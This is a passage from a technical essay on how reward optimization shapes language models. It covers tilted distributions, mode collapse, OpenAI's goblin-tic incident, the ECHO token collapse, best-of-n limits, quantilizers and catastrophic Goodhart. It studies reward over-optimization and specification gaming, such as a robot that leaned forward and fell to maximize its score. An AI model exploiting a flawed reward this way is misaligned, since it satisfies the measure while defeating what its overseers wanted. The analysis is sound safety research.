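| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The most accurate translation is the least fluent because its past tense is rare outside formal writing. Lim and colleagues also measured accuracy and fluency with a translation model. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$, Bayes' rule gives

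$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)-\log p(x)$$

The first term on the right represents accuracy and the second represents fluency. Good translations of one sentence all have a similar $\log p(y\mid x)$, so a gain in one term requires a loss in the other. In all three datasets, the correlation between the two terms was negative for most sentences. When Lim and colleagues pooled the translations of all sentences, the correlation was between +0.63 and +0.69, since some sentences are easier to translate both accurately and fluently.

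In the Llama test, the groups are the 25 sampling schemes. Answers sampled at higher temperatures had lower log probabilities and higher rewards on average, which produces the negative correlation between collections. These differences between schemes lower the correlation for single answers, so its positive sign must come from differences among answers within schemes.

### Limits of the trade-off

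The proposition alone cannot produce this reversal. If we draw every collection independently from the same model, averaging over $N$ outputs divides the covariance of log probability and reward, and both variances, by $N$. The correlation between the averages therefore equals the correlation between single outputs.

For the biased coin with a reward for heads, a tilt of $\ln 9$ per head produces lists that average 1.2 tails in 100 tosses. A collection with more heads than usual has both a higher average reward and a higher average log probability under the old coin, so there is no trade-off between them. The proposition still holds because both averages vary little from one large collection to another. For collections of 10,000 lists, their weighted sum typically varies by only about 0.05 nats.

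The negative correlation must therefore come from the sampling schemes. Each collection contained 200,000 draws, so its average typically differed from its scheme's average by about 1/450 of the standard deviation of single answers. The 50,000 collections are in effect 25 tight clusters, so the correlation of −0.93 is close to one computed from 25 points.

The proof also assumes that samples come from the optimized model itself. Sampling at another temperature changes the distribution and therefore the average of $\log\pi_\beta$, which the proof treats as constant. The straight line is thus mostly an empirical finding for these sampling schemes.

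Tan and colleagues' toy experiment has a similar limitation. They used 1,000 arbitrary objects in place of texts and constructed collections whose average log probabilities were spread evenly over ten bands. Random sampling would rarely produce such a wide spread. Among the typical collections, the correlation was −0.92.

All 25 schemes used the same trained model, so the experiment can't show whether more training against the reward would make outputs less probable under the base model.

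### The effect of more optimization

To find that out, we can differentiate the tilted distribution. Let $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization, and write $\pi_\lambda$ for the distribution at that strength. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y)=r(y)-E_\lambda[r]$$

where $E_\lambda$ is the average over the current model's outputs. This uses the fact that the derivative of $\log Z$ is the average reward. An output gains probability when its reward is above the current average. For any fixed property $f$ of the outputs, it follows that

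$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[f]=\sum_y\pi_\lambda(y)\,\big(r(y)-E_\lambda[r]\big)\,f(y)=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,r)$$

If $f$ is the reward itself, the right side is its variance, so the average reward never falls. If $f$ is the gold reward, the right side shows when over-optimization begins, which is when the gold and proxy rewards become negatively correlated among the current model's outputs. And if $f$ is the base log probability,

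$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[\log\pi_0]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log\pi_0,\,r)$$

A negative covariance moves the outputs toward improbable text, and a positive one toward predictable text.

For the coin, each extra tail lowers the log probability by 2.2 nats. With a reward for tails, the covariance is −2.2 times the variance of the number of tails. That variance starts at 9, so the average log probability initially falls by about 20 nats per unit of $\lambda$. When the coin has become fair, the rate of decline is 55 nats per unit. With a reward for heads, the average log probability initially rises by about 20 nats per unit, but the rate drops to 2.6 at 1.2% tails because the number of tails hardly varies by then.

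Real training doesn't follow the tilted distribution exactly, but a version of the formula holds for any training step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it and identifies it as the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a step multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $\omega(y)$, the average of $f$ changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,f)$, calculated over the outputs of the model before the step.

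Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The covariances summed over training closely matched this change. The experiment did not track base log probability, but the equation applies to that property too.

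Outputs can also become less probable under the base model while the trained model grows more certain of them. The entropy of the tilted distribution changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log\pi_\lambda,\,r)=-\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log\pi_0,\,r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

The last term always lowers the entropy, and its weight grows with $\lambda$. For the coin rewarded for tails, it outweighs the other term once $\lambda$ exceeds $\ln 9$, so the entropy peaks at $\lambda = \ln 9$, where the coin is fair.

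*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) briefly proves a more general form of the entropy formula, which holds for any smooth change in a model's probabilities. Approximations of the formula for real training have had mixed success. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), an approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the entropy change. The suggested reason is that the theory assumes a simpler optimization algorithm than the one used in practice.

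### Which sign does the covariance have?

The figure of +0.38 pools answers to 1,000 different prompts, but training moves probability only between answers to the same prompt. The figure therefore doesn't show that optimizing the Llama model further would make its outputs more predictable. To find out whether it would, we need the covariance within each prompt, averaged over the prompts. In the following made-up example, each prompt has two answers, which the current model gives equally often.

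| Prompt | Log probability under the base model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short question, answer 1 | −10 | 5 |
| Short question, answer 2 | −14 | 6 |
| Essay, answer 1 | −100 | 1 |
| Essay, answer 2 | −104 | 2 |

Over all four answers, the correlation is +0.96. But for both prompts the less probable answer has the higher reward (the covariance within each prompt is −1), so further optimization makes the outputs less probable.

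Rewards for different prompts also have no common zero point. If the reward model added eight points to both essay answers, the pooled correlation would change from +0.96 to −0.98, but training would have the same effect.

Length causes a similar problem. Lim and colleagues point out that a long text has a lower log probability than a short one even when both are idiomatic. If some prompts call for long answers that happen to get low rewards, the correlation pooled across prompts is positive. But if the reward model prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt, the covariance within a prompt, which is the one that matters, may well be negative.

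The pooled figure also includes answers sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, while the formula requires answers sampled from the current model's own distribution. Tan and colleagues report only the pooled correlation, but their data contain two answers per prompt for each scheme, so one could estimate the covariance within prompts by comparing these pairs.

The effect of temperature in the same experiment provides indirect evidence. Sampling whole texts at temperature $\tau$ means raising their probabilities to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. By the same derivation as before, the average reward then changes with $1/\tau$ at the rate

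$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\log\pi_\beta)=\mathrm{Cov}(r,\log\pi_0)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariances and the variance are those of the distribution at that temperature. Higher temperatures raised the average reward in the experiment, so this rate must have been negative on average. Since the variance term is positive, the covariance with the base log probability must have been clearly negative, the opposite of what +0.38 suggests.

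This inference is tentative because it assumes that the trained model matches the tilted distribution and that adjusting the temperature token by token has the same effect as adjusting it for whole texts. Length could also be the cause. One reported comparison is evidence against the inference. With nucleus sampling, the average reward was lower at a threshold of 0.95 than at 0.90, although the higher threshold keeps more improbable tokens.

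The sign of the relationship between probability and reward can also change during training. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiment, labelers compared summaries of the same post, which avoids the problem of pooling prompts. They tended to prefer the more probable summary from the small supervised model, but not from the larger model trained on human feedback. If a reward model had the same preferences, optimization would make summaries more predictable at first, but this effect would later disappear. The two models also differed in size, so training may not explain the whole difference.

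## Goblins and stock answers: when a rewarded output becomes too common

Training makes a trait more common if, among a model's answers to the same prompt, those with the trait tend to get higher rewards. This is the covariance formula in words, and it also applies to traits nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such trait, a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors, spread through several versions of ChatGPT.

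### The goblin incident

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked how often it used certain verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation, which found the cause.

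ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Its instructions described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality.

To find the cause in training, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison controls for the task, but it doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the word may have spread along with the playfulness. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by replacing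 the goblin with another image in otherwise identical answers, but it reports no such test.

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions, and OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. It probably spread further through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because developers often take those examples from model outputs. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics. It gives no figures for how much transfer and reused outputs each contributed.

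In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

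OpenAI writes only of a "reward signal", which could be a reward model trained on human comparisons, a general language model that grades answers by written instructions, or something else. The incident is therefore good evidence that a reward can spread an unintended habit, but not that a reward model trained on human preferences caused this one.

The goblin answers were fluent, and the trained models produced them readily, unlike the strange strings that direct search finds. They were atypical only in how often they mentioned goblins, which ordinary writers seldom do when explaining something. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so the problem appears only across many answers.

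A KL penalty gives little protection against this kind of habit. Suppose a base model mentions goblins in one answer in 1,000 and training raises this to one in ten, leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx0.37\text{ nats}$$

The useful summarizers of 2020 had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their base models. In the tilted distribution, a hundredfold increase in an output's frequency can require a reward advantage of only 4.7 times β, or 0.047 at β = 0.01.

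### Equally good answers and slightly better ones

Language models also have stock answers that no one has traced to a particular reward. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models tend to name invented characters Elara, while other models tend to name them Elias. When a model's answers to a prompt become this similar, researchers call it a loss of diversity or mode collapse.

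The formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities in the tilted distribution shows when a reward causes such a loss:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is one, so they keep their base ratio however weak the penalty is. For example, if a base model produces one joke nine times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the ratio remains nine to one.

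If the rarer joke scores 0.1 higher, judges would prefer it only 52.5% of the time by the Bradley–Terry formula. But at β = 0.01, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimized model tells the rarer joke about 2,400 times as often as the other.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) that such a collapse is the correct solution of the usual training objective. Better optimization would therefore not prevent it. In their example, which uses a β of 0.001 that they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by about $2.7\times10^{43}$.

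They also count it as a failure of diversity when several correct answers earn the same reward but one is far more probable under the base model. The imbalance comes from the base model, and the objective does nothing to correct it, even with a smaller β.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. Two answers end up equally probable if

$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_0(y_1)-\log\pi_0(y_2)\big)$$

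In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and a base log probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a base log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch between them at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained model favoured the first answer at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary training, all runs but one ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. The theory explains only part of this result, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's ratio, which can't account for any run that settled on 2. Chance probably contributed, since a number that comes up more often in early samples gets reinforced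 more often.

### Changing the reward to keep several answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that all good answers become equally probable. One first chooses a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, let $z$ be the one with the highest base probability. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

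while the others keep their original reward. With this reward, the weight of a good answer in the tilted distribution is

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so all good answers have the same probability. In the two-number task, many runs with the changed reward gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues used a learned reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user requests. They scored its answers with the training reward model and with another, and counted how many clearly different answers it gave to a prompt.

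| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary training (GRPO) | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary training (RLOO) | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| Changed reward, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| Changed reward, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The last row uses the KL divergence of the base model from the trained one, the reverse of the usual direction. The changed reward did best, but ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. The standard errors of these counts are about 0.25, so only the last row stands out. A measure of difference in meaning fell slightly in all four trained models.

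In the third test, a model designed drug molecules with a limited number of evaluations. The changed reward raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, although some of these increases were small compared with the variation between runs.

The method can be risky when the reward is learned. The added term is larger for answers that are less probable under the base model, so it removes the KL penalty's protection against improbable answers that score above the threshold. If a reward model gives a high score to an ungrammatical string, the new optimum makes that string as probable as a good answer. In practice, though, training can only reinforce strings that the model generates.

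### A preference for familiar text

Equal rewards would preserve the base model's variety among good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that rewards learned from people are not equal in such cases, because annotators favour familiar text. They point to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. They call this preference typicality bias and model it as a term in the base log probability:

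$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The tilted distribution is then

$$\pi_\beta(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y))/\beta}=\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the power is above one, so the optimum exaggerates the differences between base probabilities. With a power of 3, if one of two equally good jokes is nine times as probable as the other under the base model, it becomes $9^3$, or 729, times as probable. As β goes to zero, the most probable of the equally good answers approaches 100% of their combined probability.

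To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

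These estimates don't fit directly into the formula. *Verbalized Sampling* fitted them to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of the same length $T$, the power becomes

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the original formula gives a power of 6.7, but the corrected one gives only 1.06 for 100-token answers. A power of 1.06 has a mild effect, the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.95. The effect is stronger for short answers and weak penalties. At 20 tokens and β = 0.01, the power is 3.85, which turns a ratio of nine to one into about 4,700 to one.

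It's also uncertain whether α measures only familiarity. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing may well be more probable under a language model. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues found that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. That test did not control for quality, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets. Still, the result is in the same direction as the weak bias toward common words that Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

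### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it tells the same joke each time it is asked for one, but a typical list of five contains different jokes. The stated probabilities let the list reflect that some answers are more common than others.

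They tested this prompt on creative writing with several commercial and open models. The first three columns give the average diversity score out of 100, based on differences in meaning. The last three give human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different pairs of outputs were.

| Task | One answer, score | List, score | List with probabilities, score | One answer, rating | List, rating | List with probabilities, rating |
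|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The new prompt increased the diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the simple request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the simple request and 93.8% with probabilities.

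Asking for probabilities matters more when the aim is to reproduce realistic frequencies. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with how often each state occurs in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence between the two distributions, where lower means a closer match, was 0.54 for repeated single answers, 0.44 for a list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities.

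*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that models can describe a distribution but don't follow it when they answer repeatedly, and traces this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Much of the variety is therefore still available after training. But a prompt that restores it doesn't show what suppressed it, and would presumably work just as well if typicality bias had played no part.

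### High ranking accuracy with failed output

In the cases so far, the answers became too similar but remained readable. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, October 2026) describes models that ended up repeating a single meaningless token. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers about driving situations by the severity of their consequences. The training raised the average log probability per token of better answers relative to worse ones, without a separate reward model.

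On 600 new sets of answers, the trained model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote its own answers, it almost always repeated "textt". That token had received 89% of the probability that training took away from other tokens. With enough training, 14 of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way. Twelve repeated one token, and two produced mostly variants of "collision" or "crash".

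The cause lies in what the ranking objective leaves out. Li and colleagues found that training added nearly the same shift to the model's internal state at every position, in good and bad answers alike. If $h$ is the state, $b$ the shift and $W$ the matrix of fixed vectors with which the model scores each possible next token, the scores become

$$W(h+b)=Wh+Wb$$

The term $Wb$ raises the scores of the same tokens in every context. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered the log probability of both the better and the worse answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by less than 3. The objective depends only on that difference, so the damage barely affected it. When Li and colleagues added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, the copy also collapsed, but random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse. Subtracting half of the shift's effect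 from the collapsed Llama model's token scores removed the repetition on all 60 test prompts.

Whether a model collapses depends on how hard the objective pushes the two answers apart. The table compares three objectives for Llama-2-7B on general chat data. The second column gives the difference in log probability per token at which the objective almost stops pushing them apart. A reward model judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

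| Objective | Difference at which it stops | Repetitive or nearly empty answers | Answers better than the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by average log probability | 42 nats | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, a variant with a target difference | 2.4 nats | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, three times as long | 2.4 nats | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 nats | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 nats | 1% | 66% |

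Ordinary DPO therefore didn't collapse. SimPO's answers turned into strings of unrelated words before they became repetitive, so a count of repetitions misses the early failure. Across 17 runs, models that ranked new pairs better tended to write worse answers (rank correlation −0.78). Reward models rather than people judged the answers, but the failure in the collapsed runs is obvious without a judge.

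Both "textt" and the goblins are probable under the trained model, but only "textt" was extremely improbable under the base model. So we can't tell from low diversity after training whether the outputs were typical before it. The "textt" failure resembles the three-answer example from Rafailov and colleagues, in which probability can move to an answer that annotators never judged.

### Narrowing before any reward

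Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning before they optimize a reward, and this stage can reduce variety too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning at each training stage. They used 7-billion-parameter models from the open Olmo 3 family and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in this diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

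| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, which probably explains the large first drop in diversity. The Instruct version used more varied sources and lost more of its diversity to DPO. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model (RL-Zero) preserved nearly all the variety, but the resulting models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

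Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, so most of the loss on the second test was a narrowing of the correct answers. In story writing, diversity fell by 63%, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

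Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar order of events when they asked two other open model families for random choices, such as a digit or the roll of a die. The base models' preferences depended heavily on wording, and a model could favour 7 with one phrasing and 1 with another. After supervised fine-tuning, 100 different phrasings all produced nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched one that the base model had already produced for some phrasing. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly shifted more probability onto the most likely answers in that distribution.

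*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study that disagrees, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The results may differ because the studies used different fine-tuning examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the chance that two of a model's answers are the same to the chance that two people's answers are the same. They prove that these chances differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the model from the human distribution. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore match their variety, whether high or low.

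Researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on real survey responses. Three of the models started with median coincidence rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough data all four came close to it. On programming tasks, some models were initially too varied and others too uniform, and fine-tuning moved both kinds toward the human level. So although supervised fine-tuning on a few models' outputs can make a model's answers less varied, fine-tuning on many people's answers can restore the variety.

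This limits how much narrowing we can attribute to rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the diversity of single answers from Tulu 3, another open model, fell from 22.5% before any of this training to 5.3% after DPO, but that drop combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The KL penalty also usually measures distance from the fine-tuned model, not the original one. If fine-tuning has already made one of two equally good answers rare, a reward that scores them equally will leave it rare.

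## Limits on optimization: best-of-n, KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Training made one Llama model repeat "textt" almost endlessly, although its base model hardly ever wrote it. Best-of-n could not have done this with any practical number of draws, because it raises the probability of any kind of output by a factor of at most $n$. A limit on KL divergence does not cap this factor.

### The factor of n

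Suppose a fraction $q$ of the base model's samples share some fault. Best-of-n can return a faulty output only if at least one of the $n$ draws is faulty, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n\le nq$$

This is true for every reward, even one that scores faulty outputs highest.

It also limits the KL divergence. No output becomes more than $n$ times as probable, so no log ratio exceeds $\log n$, and neither does their average. A closer calculation lowers the limit by almost one nat. Give each sample a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of base samples that score lower, and spread repeated copies of one output evenly over the interval it occupies. The ranks of base samples are then uniform. Best-of-n picks the highest of $n$ uniform ranks, which has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of ranks is

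$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Several ranks can belong to the same output. Merging them cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence over ranks is an upper bound on the divergence over outputs.

Earlier papers, including those by Stiennon et al. and Gao et al., treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) shows that it can give a value far above the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in $n$ draws, which is usually true of long texts.

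Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as measured by the reward. Nine draws are enough for 90%, and 99 draws for 99%. They conclude that fewer than 1,000 draws give a very good trade-off between win rate and divergence.

### Two policies at ten nats

Best-of-n reaches a KL limit of 10 nats at about 60,000 draws. If a fault has a probability of one in a billion under the base model, best-of-n with that many draws returns a faulty output at most 6 times in 100,000.

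Another policy could put a share $p$ of its probability on faulty outputs and otherwise keep the base model's proportions. Its KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For $q=10^{-9}$ this comes to 9.7 nats at $p=0.5$ and reaches 10 nats at about $p=0.52$. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows both a model that almost never has the fault and one that has it in half its answers. At $p=0.5$ the faulty outputs have become 500 million times as probable, but only the logarithm of that factor, about 20, enters the KL divergence.

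Reinforcement learning can optimize toward the faulty policy even if the reward contains only a moderate error. At β = 0.05, scoring about one point higher than all other outputs is enough for faulty outputs to make up half of the tilted distribution.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed for AI systems in general, is also based on a cap on the ratio of probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. If the base distribution consists of things people would do, the result is a fairly ordinary action with a high score.

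No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable. If $c(y)\ge0$ is a cost that the score overlooks, then

$$\sum_y\pi_q(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,c(y)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the base distribution's average cost, for any cost function. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the overrated output C has a base probability of 2%. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps this 2% and another 8% from A, so it returns C 20% of the time. Its average quality is 0.80, compared with 0.743 for the base model. A 0.02-quantilizer always returns C.

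Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains when a quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution, offers the best available guarantee. Suppose the score never underrates an output and overrates the base distribution's outputs by $k$ points on average. The quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average score minus $k/q$. For any other policy, the worst case is that the entire error falls on the output whose probability rose by the largest factor relative to the base distribution. That factor determines the largest possible loss, and among all policies with the same largest factor, the quantilizer has the highest average score.

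The guarantee disappears if the score can also underrate outputs without limit. Huge underestimates for some outputs can then cancel huge overestimates for others, so the average error can be small even when both are present. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For instance, if a system chooses each of ten steps with a separate 0.1-quantilizer, a bad sequence of steps can become up to $10^{10}$ times as probable.

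Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In one game, a one-legged robot had to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three games. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the leaning game, with $q=0.01$, and did slightly worse in the other two.

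### A rare, enormous error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what a KL penalty can guarantee when the proxy reward is the true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every $s>0$,

$$e^{sx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as }x\to\infty$$

which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially.

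Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of these policies approaches a value no higher than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

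To prove it, pick a large threshold $t$ and move a share $c/t$ of the probability onto outputs whose reward exceeds $t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The table gives two examples with $c=10$ in which, for simplicity, the reward consists only of the error.

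| Chance that the error exceeds $x$ | Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail and the higher threshold, 99,999 of 100,000 outputs are as ordinary as the base model's, and the remaining one accounts for the whole gain. The average reward can therefore be extremely high while most outputs remain typical. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because its normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite for every β. No policy is optimal, because a slightly rarer and larger error always improves the objective.

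Replacing the KL penalty with a hard reward threshold does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, then the average quality of outputs above the threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Nearly all outputs that pass a very high threshold do so because of a large error. As $q$ shrinks, a quantilizer would select the same outputs.

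### Light tails and independence

For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the conclusion is the opposite. If quality has no upper limit, the optimum's average quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. When $Z$ is finite, we can see why quality never falls by splitting the exponential factor:

$$e^{(X+V)/\beta}=e^{X/\beta}\,e^{V/\beta}$$

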